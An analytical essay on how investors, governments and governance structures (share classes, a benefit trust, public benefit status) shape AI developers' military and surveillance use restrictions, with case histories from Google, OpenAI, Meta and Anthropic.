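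Garrett and Ivanov (2022), in *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, compared borrowers that had relied on the five banks with other Texas borrowers, before and after the laws. Borrowing became more expensive for those that had relied on the banks, and fewer underwriters bid for their bonds. Garrett and Ivanov estimated that Texas governments would pay an extra $303–532 million in interest, or 0.9–1.7% of the $32 billion they borrowed in the first eight months.

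Part of the cost therefore fell on the governments that could no longer use the banks. The Pentagon was in a similar position. Insiders told Axios that competitors might need months to match Claude's usefulness in warfare. Retaliation may be less likely to last when it also hurts the government, but the Texas case shows that politicians will sometimes accept the cost, especially when taxpayers bear it.

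Garrett and Ivanov did not measure the banks' cost of capital, but the lost business was probably too small to affect it. If the five banks would have underwritten a third of the $32 billion for a 0.5% fee, together they lost about $53 million in eight months, a rate of $80 million a year. JPMorgan Chase, one of the five, earned about $48 billion in 2021. Texas also left private companies free to keep using the banks, whereas Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic's customers choose between Claude and the military.

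A loss that hardly matters to shareholders can still change a company's policy. Citigroup, another of the five, had required retailers it did business with to restrict gun sales, including to customers under 21. Texas shut the bank out of much of the state's bond market in 2023 over this policy. Citigroup dropped the policy in June 2025, when the Trump administration was also pressing banks to serve the gun industry. An AI developer could likewise abandon a use restriction under political pressure even if the restriction had never raised its cost of capital.

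## How investors can press a company, and what shields it

Politicians pushed Citigroup into dropping its policy. Investors can also make a company drop a restriction, and some of their methods work even if its cost of capital never changes. They can withhold new money, sell their shares, vote, demand board seats, sue or back a takeover. Staff who own shares can also press the company. Each method works only under certain conditions, and Anthropic has designed its ownership so that few of those conditions hold.

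### Selling and voting

Economists call selling shares "exit", and voting them or lobbying managers "voice". Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compared the two in *Exit versus Voice*, using a model where companies can either cause harm or pay to avoid it. Voice works better if most investors care even slightly about other people. Exit works better if most are purely selfish, though in that case neither usually gives the best outcome for society.

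Voice works well in the first case because a vote costs a diversified shareholder very little. Suppose a refusal costs the company δ and spares society a harm h. A shareholder who owns a fraction θ of the company, and gives other people's welfare a weight λ, votes to keep the refusal if, roughly,

λ × (h − δ) > θ × δ

Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, and its refusal costs it $15 billion but prevents $20 billion of harm, a net benefit of $5 billion. Someone with $1.5 million of its shares owns a millionth of the company and loses $15,000. They vote to keep the refusal if λ × $5 billion is more than $15,000, so any λ above 0.000003 is enough.

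By the same reasoning, purely selfish shareholders would vote to remove any restriction they expected to cost them money. Unselfish shareholders would do the same if they thought the refused use did little harm, or that a rival would supply it anyway. A vote on military AI would therefore depend heavily on what shareholders believed about the harm.

Selling shares raises a company's required return only if the sellers refuse to hold them at any price, so it gives little leverage to investors who object only to the lost income. Even then, if the company isn't issuing shares, a lower share price affects it mainly by reducing the wealth of its managers and staff. Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a 2% fall would cost each of them about $400 million on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which makes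 the personal loss smaller.

Investors can win a vote only if their shares carry enough votes. Even in an ordinary US company, shareholder proposals about how to run the business are usually only advisory, so shareholders' real threat is to vote out the directors. At Anthropic, public shareholders normally cannot do that.

### Withholding new money

Investors who refuse to join a company's next funding round hurt it only if it needs money before it can earn it and cannot raise it from someone else. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that before its public offering, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company itself as the seller of 97% of the shares on offer. If that proportion held when the offering grew to $81.3 billion, Anthropic raised about $79 billion,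 which would bring its cash to about $210 billion.

Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports at least $475 billion in promised cloud computing purchases, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. Other totals range from the $417 billion in future leases reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) to Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion. The totals probably differ because they count different contracts. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the computers, but most of its customers can cut their spending with little or no notice. In June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

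Whether Anthropic needs investors again depends mostly on its growth. Suppose it pays the $750 billion evenly over seven years, about $107 billion a year, and has other costs of $20 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, a rate of $67 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would be short by $60 billion a year and would run out of cash in three and a half years. If revenue doubled, Anthropic would not need new money.

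A use restriction makes little difference to this calculation, because losing 1% of revenue would add less than $1 billion to a yearly shortfall of $60 billion. But a company that is short of money for any reason has to accept its investors' terms, and those could include dropping the restriction. Investors could also demand votes or board seats, so withholding money is the one way of pressing a company that could remove its protections against all the others.

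### Suppliers that are also investors

Some of Anthropic's most important investors also sell it computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Suppliers with that much business at stake have a strong interest in keeping Anthropic solvent and growing, so they would gain little by withholding money over one military contract, unless the government threatened their own business.

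Suppliers have some influence over Anthropic through their financing contracts, without having to argue about ethics. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If refusing certain uses made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding as well as sales, even if nobody at Google objected to the refusal. The targets are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how close Anthropic is to missing one.

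The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%.

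The 9% rate is one of the few figures for Anthropic's cost of capital available in a public contract. The agreement took effect on 31 March 2026, less than a month after the supply-chain risk designation, but the rate provides little evidence of the dispute's effect. We have no similar contract from before the designation to compare it with, and Broadcom also profits from the chips, so it might accept a lower rate than an ordinary lender would.

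### Staff who own shares

Staff can press a company when enough of them agree and it would struggle to replace them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Many employees had expected to sell shares in a deal that the crisis put at risk, but they also had other reasons to want him back. A later review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a disagreement about safety, had led to the dismissal.

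To press against a use restriction, staff must also care more about the share price than about the restriction. An employee with $5 million of shares loses $50,000 if a refusal lowers the price by 1%. Some would accept that loss to avoid working on autonomous weapons. At Anthropic, staff opinion seems to have protected the restrictions, since some investors thought Amodei could not give in without alienating employees. That could change if the company hires thousands of people who care less about its mission.

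### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates the right to a share of its profits from the right to control it.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
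| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so it decides those votes, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Any four of the seven co-founders can direct its vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Selling more Class A shares doesn't reduce that percentage, so a new investor cannot buy a voting majority while the Class F share exists.

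Public shareholders can still decide a general vote if the co-founders fail to reach a majority among themselves, because the Class F votes then follow the Class A votes. But the co-founders own many Class A shares, and Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the company that owns it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

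The Class N shares keep Anthropic's largest partners from voting. Amazon has also accepted a 12% cap on its stake. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares, but those votes count only towards the 49.9%.

Before the offering, investors who held voting preferred shares, the kind Anthropic sold in private rounds, elected one of the seven directors, as loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. If that director did not approve certain issues of new shares, investors received protection against dilution. Now the co-founders fill all three seats outside the trust's control. A board seat is useful to investors mainly for information and persuasion, since one director out of seven cannot change the usage policy.

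### Public benefit status and lawsuits

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty makes it harder for a shareholder to argue in court that directors broke the law by refusing a profitable contract. It does not oblige them to refuse, so directors who sincerely believed that autonomous weapons served the public benefit could approve their sale.

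An ordinary corporation also has considerable freedom, because American courts usually defer to directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. CVS, for example, needed no special legal status to stop selling tobacco. A lawsuit over a use restriction is therefore likely to succeed only if directors acted in bad faith, had a personal interest in the decision or misled investors.

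Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also limits who can sue over the balancing duty. Shareholders of a listed company must together own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which a fund can easily meet. Enforcing the agreement behind Anthropic's trust requires a far larger stake. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders must have held 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year and must keep them throughout the case. The calculation leaves out the Class F share and shares that trustees own. If every other share had a vote, 10% would be worth about $150 billion. Class N shares have no vote, so the real figure is lower, but still out of reach for almost any investor.

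### Takeovers

A buyer who dislikes a restriction can sometimes acquire the company and change the policy. This requires enough money, willing sellers and shares that carry control. Someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still face the co-founders' 50.1% and the trust's four directors.

The company has also prepared for the end of the Class F share. Its board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Only one group would be up for election each year, so a hostile shareholder would need to win at least two annual elections to replace most of the board. The trust would still choose a majority of the directors as long as it kept its share.

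Public benefit status matters more in a takeover than in daily business. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control for cash, they must generally seek the best price for shareholders. Anthropic's directors could also weigh its public purpose and turn down a higher bid from a buyer who planned to drop the use restrictions.

### Who can overrule whom

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Four seats were filled in October 2026, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so it cannot order Amodei to keep a restriction. But it can replace four of the seven directors, who together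 have enough votes to dismiss him.

A vacancy weakens that threat. In early October the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, so the six directors could split evenly. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties. One of the trust's four seats also has extra approval requirements.

The co-founders cannot remove the trust's directors by an ordinary vote, but Mowshowitz concludes that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Outside investors cannot do so alone. The trustees also need information and determination to use the trust's powers. The co-founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing the trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

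The trust has a more direct role in some decisions to release models. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust and the board must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already poses. That rule does not cover requests for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's structure therefore protects its leaders' freedom to refuse business, but it also leaves them free to reverse a refusal. If Amodei and most of the board decided to accept the Pentagon's terms, public shareholders who bought shares because of the restrictions could not stop them by voting.

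### OpenAI and Alphabet

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director, so a single body has the powers that Anthropic divides between its trust and co-founders. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which could make them reluctant to overrule it.

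Alphabet, Google's parent, is an ordinary corporation, with no trust or foundation choosing its directors. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes through shares with ten votes each, so they can ignore other shareholders almost as easily as Anthropic's co-founders can. Google still withdrew its promise not to build AI for weapons, so founder control is not enough to preserve a restriction.

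### What investors charge for giving up control

Investors might pay less for shares without real votes, because they cannot remove managers who waste money. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that US companies with two classes of shares were worth less when insiders had more votes, and worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits. Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the general votes but own about 9% of the company at the offering price. After giving away 80% of their shares, they would own less than 2%.

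Returns after listing suggest that companies with more than one share class have not disappointed investors. According to Lichtenberg, the finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies of this kind beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference, about 7 points a year, is far too large to be a higher required return. Raising the required return by that much would cut the example company's value from 200 to 83. More likely, founders with unusually good businesses can insist on keeping control, and the businesses then do better than investors expected.

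Alphabet has publicly traded voting and non-voting shares with the same claim on profits. In recent years their prices have usually been within about 1% of each other, so investors pay almost nothing for a vote that cannot change the result. Because founder control affects both prices, comparing them does not show what investors would pay for Alphabet if its founders had no special votes.

Founder control can also raise a company's cost of capital by keeping its shares out of stock indexes. From 2017 to 2023, S&P Dow Jones Indices kept new companies with several share classes out of the S&P 500, so funds that tracked the index could not buy them as part of it. The end of that rule removed the most obvious source of this added cost. Dual-class shares are also now common, appearing in 41% of US public offerings in 2025, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

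There is less evidence on public benefit status. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a public benefit corporation in 2021, after shareholders approved the change with about 99% of the votes cast. They probably didn't expect a large discount, but Veeva gave up no important line of business. The share prices of other public benefit corporations have varied widely and are weak evidence about the effect of legal status. Shares in the insurer Lemonade more than doubled on their first day in 2020, while the shoe company Allbirds listed in 2021 and later lost over 90% of its value.

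### How investors priced Anthropic's governance

Before Anthropic's offering, analysts were unsure how much its governance would matter. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook (2026) gave the company 8.0 for governance but thought the prospectus could move that score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range of any item it rated. The range extended further down than up because PitchBook did not yet know whether the founders would take control or whether the trust would keep its status.

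Anthropic's existing shareholders had a more direct say. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked them to approve the founders' special share. They had a strong reason to reject a change that would sharply reduce the value of their stock just before it became easier to sell. The plan went ahead, so they probably expected any discount to be small, although some may have approved it only to stay on good terms with the founders.

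Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its decisions might not put short-term financial results first, and that Class A holders generally could not affect the outcome of a vote. Buyers in November still paid a price above the range Anthropic had first proposed, though that range may already have included a discount for these risks, as it may have for the Pentagon dispute.

### Founder control and use restrictions have separate prices

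A low price for Anthropic's shares would not show that investors objected to its use restrictions, because they might be reacting to founder control or to other costs of its mission. Meta's founder also controls his company, and investors may worry about his spending for reasons unrelated to refused contracts. CVS, which had no controlling founder, gave up tobacco. Anthropic also put about 5% of its shares, worth around $70 billion at the offering price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. If these were new shares, other shareholders' claim on future profits shrank by about 5%, probably much more than they lose from the two refused military uses.

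The effects of founder control and use restrictions are hard to separate because control makes a restriction last longer. In an earlier example, a company refused a line of business that would have grown quickly and was worth 5.6% of the company's value. If investors see a 50% chance that an ordinary board would soon drop the restriction and recover that value, they would take about 2.8% off the share price. If founder control reduces the chance to 10%, they would take off about 5%. Founder control would then seem to cost about 2.2% of the company's value, even if investors trusted the founders in every other respect. That entire difference comes from lost income rather than a higher required return.

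Two future events could help separate the effect of use restrictions from the effect of founder control. If Anthropic dropped a restriction while the founders kept control, the change in its share price would show what investors thought the restriction cost. If the Class F share expired while the usage policy stayed the same, the price change would mostly reflect founder control and any new doubt about how long the policy would last.

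## AI use restrictions that were loosened, and whether investors caused it

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each loosened a rule that had kept their AI from military or intelligence users. Investors may have wanted this, but so did the US government. The companies were also competing with one another and with Chinese developers, and some executives had probably changed their minds about military work.

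| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Promises not to build AI for weapons or some kinds of surveillance |
| June 2020 | Amazon, Microsoft | Stop US police from using their facial recognition |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Lets selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence |
| November 2024 | Meta | Exempts US defence users from its military ban |
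| February 2025 | Google | Removes its 2018 promise |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Decides to seek investment from Gulf states |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Narrows its ban on political content |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Refuses to drop two limits on military use |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", with some limits |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Keeps its weapons and surveillance bans in a new usage policy |

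### What would point to investors

The best evidence that investors caused these changes would be a letter from an investor asking a company to drop a restriction, a financing contract that required the company to drop it, or a shareholder vote in favour of dropping it. No such evidence is publicly known for any of the changes.

Loosening a restriction around the time of a fundraising is weaker evidence of investor influence than it looks, because AI developers raise money so often. Anthropic announced funding rounds in early September 2025, mid-February 2026 and late May 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. About four-fifths of the days in that period were within two months of one of those events, so a policy change on a random day would probably have looked connected to fundraising.

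The founders of Google and Meta control those companies' votes, and a non-profit board controlled OpenAI in January 2024, so investors could not outvote the people in charge of any of the three. They could still try to persuade these companies, or refuse OpenAI new money. But if investors force companies to drop restrictions, this should happen mainly where they can outvote the managers.

The kind of restriction also matters, because investors benefit from any profitable lawful use, while a government presses only for the uses it wants. Most of the loosened restrictions in the table had blocked uses that governments wanted.

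### Google's pledge from 2018 to 2025

Google's employees, rather than its investors, brought about its 2018 pledge to limit AI work. In April, thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract involving drone footage, and dozens resigned the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). On 7 June, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

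The pledge's effect on Alphabet's share price is impossible to isolate. Google had told staff a week earlier that it would not renew the Maven contract, so part of the news was already out. The contract was also small for Alphabet. Even if it had grown to $250 million a year, the highest figure in press reports, it would have added about 0.2% to the company's 2017 revenue of $111 billion.

The pledge may have cost more that October, when Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The contract would have brought in at most about $1 billion a year, or 0.7% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue.

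On 4 February 2025, Google removed its 2018 list of restrictions. *Responsible AI* gives the replacement text, in which Google says that its work will "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and that it will assess whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 list already had a similar test for technologies likely to cause overall harm, but its bans on weapons and surveillance applied regardless of the benefits. Under the new text, Google can build a weapon if it judges that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

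Google's main explanation was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership", which it thought democracies should win. It also argued that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. *Google owner drops pledge not to use AI for making weapons* (Kollewe, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the same point about national security. A year later, Google (2026) said the new principles reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". These statements could reflect a real change of belief, a wish for government business, or both. They are weak evidence against investor pressure, since a company that had given in to its shareholders would be unlikely to admit it.

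Other circumstances suggest that the government and competitors influenced Google's decision. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended. OpenAI and Meta had already opened their models to military users. Google's employees had also become less able to resist. In April 2024, the company fired about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

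Alphabet's shares fell 8% the day after the removal, but probably for other reasons. Google had announced the removal just before Alphabet published its quarterly results. Sophia's *Alphabet shares fall as cloud growth concerns and AI spending rattle investors* attributed the fall to disappointing cloud revenue and a plan to invest $75 billion in 2025, 29% more than analysts expected. None of the analysts quoted in the article mentioned weapons.

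Any gain from dropping the pledge would have been far too small to detect in Alphabet's share price that day. If dropping it let Alphabet earn an extra $300 million a year from military customers, that would be 0.3% of its 2024 profit of about $100 billion and would have added roughly $7 billion to its market value. The fall in the share price erased about $180 billion. Shareholders had little to gain from pressing Google to drop the pledge, and the founders could have ignored them anyway, so government demand and competition explain the removal better.

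### OpenAI from a ban to "all lawful purposes"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited uses with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and kept "develop or use weapons" as an example, but dropped "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission. It mentioned a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

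The circumstantial case for investor influence is stronger at OpenAI than at Google. OpenAI changed the policy seven weeks after investors helped Altman return as chief executive. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor who has long studied AI, and Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, pointed out to The Intercept that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, resold its software and was a major defence contractor. Microsoft could therefore make money by selling OpenAI's models to the armed forces.

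However, Microsoft's interest came from reselling the software, and a reseller with no stake in OpenAI would have had the same reason to want the ban removed. In August 2023, before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI had also agreed to support a DARPA cybersecurity competition. There is no public evidence that Microsoft or any other investor asked for the change, so government demand is the better-supported explanation.

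OpenAI then moved further into military work. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026, hours after the government acted against Anthropic, it agreed to supply its models for classified work.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company still refuses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and it forbids the models to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

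OpenAI relies on other safeguards to close this gap. It provides its models only through the cloud, where it can run its own safety filters, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself. It also says that later changes to laws or policies could not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to today's versions. But Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the contract seemed to protect less than OpenAI claimed, and The Intercept (2026) complained that the public had no proof of the protections.

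On 2 March, three days after the agreement was announced, OpenAI added a sentence that bars anyone from deliberately using its system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Public criticism seems to have led OpenAI to tighten a restriction faster than investors are known to have gotten any company to loosen one.

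The government's role in the 2026 agreement is clear, because Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" terms for all the department's AI contracts. Competition mattered too, since Anthropic's refusal left an opening for a rival. OpenAI said it also wanted to calm relations between the government and AI developers. OpenAI raised money at around the same time, but the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic determined the date of the agreement. Investors may have welcomed the deal because it made retaliation against OpenAI less likely, but their approval would not show that they caused it.

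### Meta's exception for defence users

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, under a policy that forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". In November 2024 it made an exception for US government agencies and their contractors, Deccan Herald reported. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) names Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the companies that would bring Llama to the government. Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that American open models needed to succeed over Chinese ones.

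Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model to build a military chatbot. GZERO Media said the chatbot was designed for tasks such as intelligence analysis and command decision-making. The ban had failed to stop a Chinese military project, while American contractors that respected it could not use Llama for military work. This gave Meta a political reason to change the policy, and perhaps also evidence that the ban was doing little good.

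Investors probably did not cause Meta to make an exception for defence users. Meta did not charge those users for downloading Llama, so the exception brought in little direct revenue, and Mark Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the shareholder votes. Meta might still have expected the exception to earn political goodwill that would help its main business, which shareholders would have liked.

The restriction remained in force for other users, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which applies to models released in 2025, still includes the military ban. Meta extended its exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in late 2024, and to more American allies in September 2025, according to its *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025). Limiting the exception to the United States and its allies suggests that politics mattered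 more to Meta than finding as many customers as possible.

### Anthropic's decision to take Gulf money

The clearest case of an AI company changing a policy because it needed capital involved a limit on whose money it took, not on how customers used its product. Anthropic had earlier declined Saudi money. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, despite the risk of enriching dictators. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, according to The American Bazaar, which says Anthropic needed the money to stay competitive.

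That September, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Gulf wealth a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. Anthropic's announcement named more than 15 large investors, including the Qatari fund, in addition to the three firms that led the round. With so many other shareholders, Qatar had little power to dictate Anthropic's usage policy, and nothing suggests that it tried.

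Refusing certain investors affects the cost of capital more directly than refusing certain uses. In Merton's model, a company that turns investors away raises its required return, just as if they had refused to buy. Suppose Gulf funds provide a third of the money available for the largest private AI deals, and investors require an extra 4 percentage points a year for putting so much into one company. Without the Gulf funds, the other investors would have to put in 50% more, and the extra return would rise to about 6 points. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a developer short of capital might drop its restrictions on investors before its restrictions on uses.

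Competition was the underlying cause, because Anthropic needed so much capital mainly to keep up with its rivals' spending on computing power. Amodei does not seem to have changed his moral view. He called the arrangement "a real downside", but also wrote that never letting a bad person benefit was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's usage policy has become stricter in some ways and looser in others. The table compares the June 2024 policy with the current one, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026.

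| Subject | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No designing, producing, marketing or distributing weapons | No designing, producing or testing them, and no software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement"; only illegal sales barred |
| Surveillance | No tracking of location, emotional state or communication without consent | Also covers biometrics, movements, online activities and associations |
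| Police | No official use, apart from office work and searches for missing people | No use for listed purposes, such as predictive policing or suggesting whom to arrest |
| Politics | No promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" | No deception, impersonation or voter suppression |
| Lending | No promoting payday and similar loans that exploit vulnerable people | No "predatory lending" |
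| Sexual content | No explicit content or erotic chat | Same wording |

The police rules show how a change of wording can loosen a restriction. In 2024, Anthropic barred all official police use outside a short list of exceptions. Now police may generally do what the policy does not forbid. When Anthropic rewrote this part in September 2025, it said the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". That may describe how it already applied the old rules, but the present text gives police more room for uses it does not mention. However, the policy now explicitly forbids using Claude even to suggest whom to investigate or charge, which the 2024 version did not.

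Anthropic's looser rules on political use opened a lawful market, since campaigns and lobbyists can pay for speeches and leaflets. Anthropic said it wanted to allow legitimate political discussion and research. Any pressure for the change more likely came from customers who had run into the old ban than from investors, who would hardly have noticed the lost sales.

Anthropic has also made exceptions in individual contracts. When it introduced exceptions for foreign intelligence work in June 2024, it said it was adapting its terms to governments' "unique needs, missions, and legal authorities". This suggests it was responding to government demand, and perhaps that it believed such work does good, since its examples included fighting human trafficking and giving early warning of military action.

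The November 2026 policy took effect a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, which would have been a natural time to drop some restrictions if public investors had insisted on it. Instead, the company went public with more detailed rules on weapons and surveillance than in 2024, and the new policy for its customers still forbids facial recognition and battlefield management. But the offering was in heavy demand and the co-founders kept control, so Anthropic may have been in a strong enough position to ignore any objections.

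### Shareholders who asked for tighter limits

Most of the shareholder votes on record were on proposals aimed at more restrictions. In May 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on a proposal to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless the board concluded that the technology did not threaten civil rights. The proposal won 2.4% of the votes. A milder one, for an independent study of the risks, won 27.5%. Three years later, a proposal for a report on how Amazon checks what customers do with its surveillance products won about 40%.

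The gap between 2.4% and 27.5% suggests that many investors wanted to know about a product's risks but did not want to ban it. Some may have worried about lawsuits or lost customers rather than civil rights. Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition a year after the 2019 vote, but the protests after George Floyd's murder are a much more likely cause than the failed proposals.

Proposals at Microsoft and Alphabet have usually asked for reports too. A request that Microsoft report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation won about 21% of the vote in December 2023, and a similar one at Alphabet won about 18% in June 2024. If Alphabet's founders cast their 51% of the votes against it, more than a third of the remaining votes were in favour.

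In 2025, a group of Microsoft shareholders concerned about the Israeli military asked the company to report on how well it prevented customers from using its technology to violate human rights. Before the vote, The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and in September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. Shareholders rejected the proposal in December. Microsoft had enforced a restriction against a paying customer while some of its investors were asking it to do more, but the news reports and staff protests probably influenced it more than the shareholders did.

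These votes cannot show what investors say in private. A large fund that wants a company to accept a military contract can call the company's managers instead of filing a proposal. Public proposals also come disproportionately from religious orders, campaign groups and small ethical funds. Still, investors have filed no well-known proposal for any of the three companies to drop a limit on military or surveillance work.

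### Restrictions that lasted

Some AI restrictions have survived for years. Amazon's and Microsoft's limits on police facial recognition outlasted the protests that led to them. Anthropic has kept its ban on sexual content through at least five funding events, despite the large market for such content. If investors routinely got companies to loosen any restriction that cost money, these should have been at risk too.

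OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for verified adults, which Altman announced in October 2025, does not fit the pattern, because no defence ministry had asked for it. Competition for consumers could explain the change, as could a wish to show investors more revenue. It is also hard to interpret why a rule survives when it gives up little revenue. Facial recognition for the police was a negligible part of Amazon's sales, so shareholders had almost no reason to object to restricting it.

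The strongest example is Anthropic, which in 2026 refused to drop the two limits even though the government retaliated and some investors urged it to settle. But it is only one company, and investors were competing to invest in it.

### Etsy, Ben & Jerry's and Danone

AI developers have had outside shareholders for only a few years. Older companies with social commitments give a longer record of what happens after a stock market listing or a sale, and investors had a more visible role in some of those companies.

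Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, listed its shares in 2015 at $16. It was then a certified B Corporation, a label the non-profit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. By early 2017 the shares cost about $10. The investment firm Black-and-White Capital publicly demanded changes that May, and two larger investors, TPG and Dragoneer, bought stakes. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff. Later that year Etsy gave up its B Corporation certification, because keeping it would have required the company to become a public benefit corporation. The share price had roughly doubled by the end of 2017.

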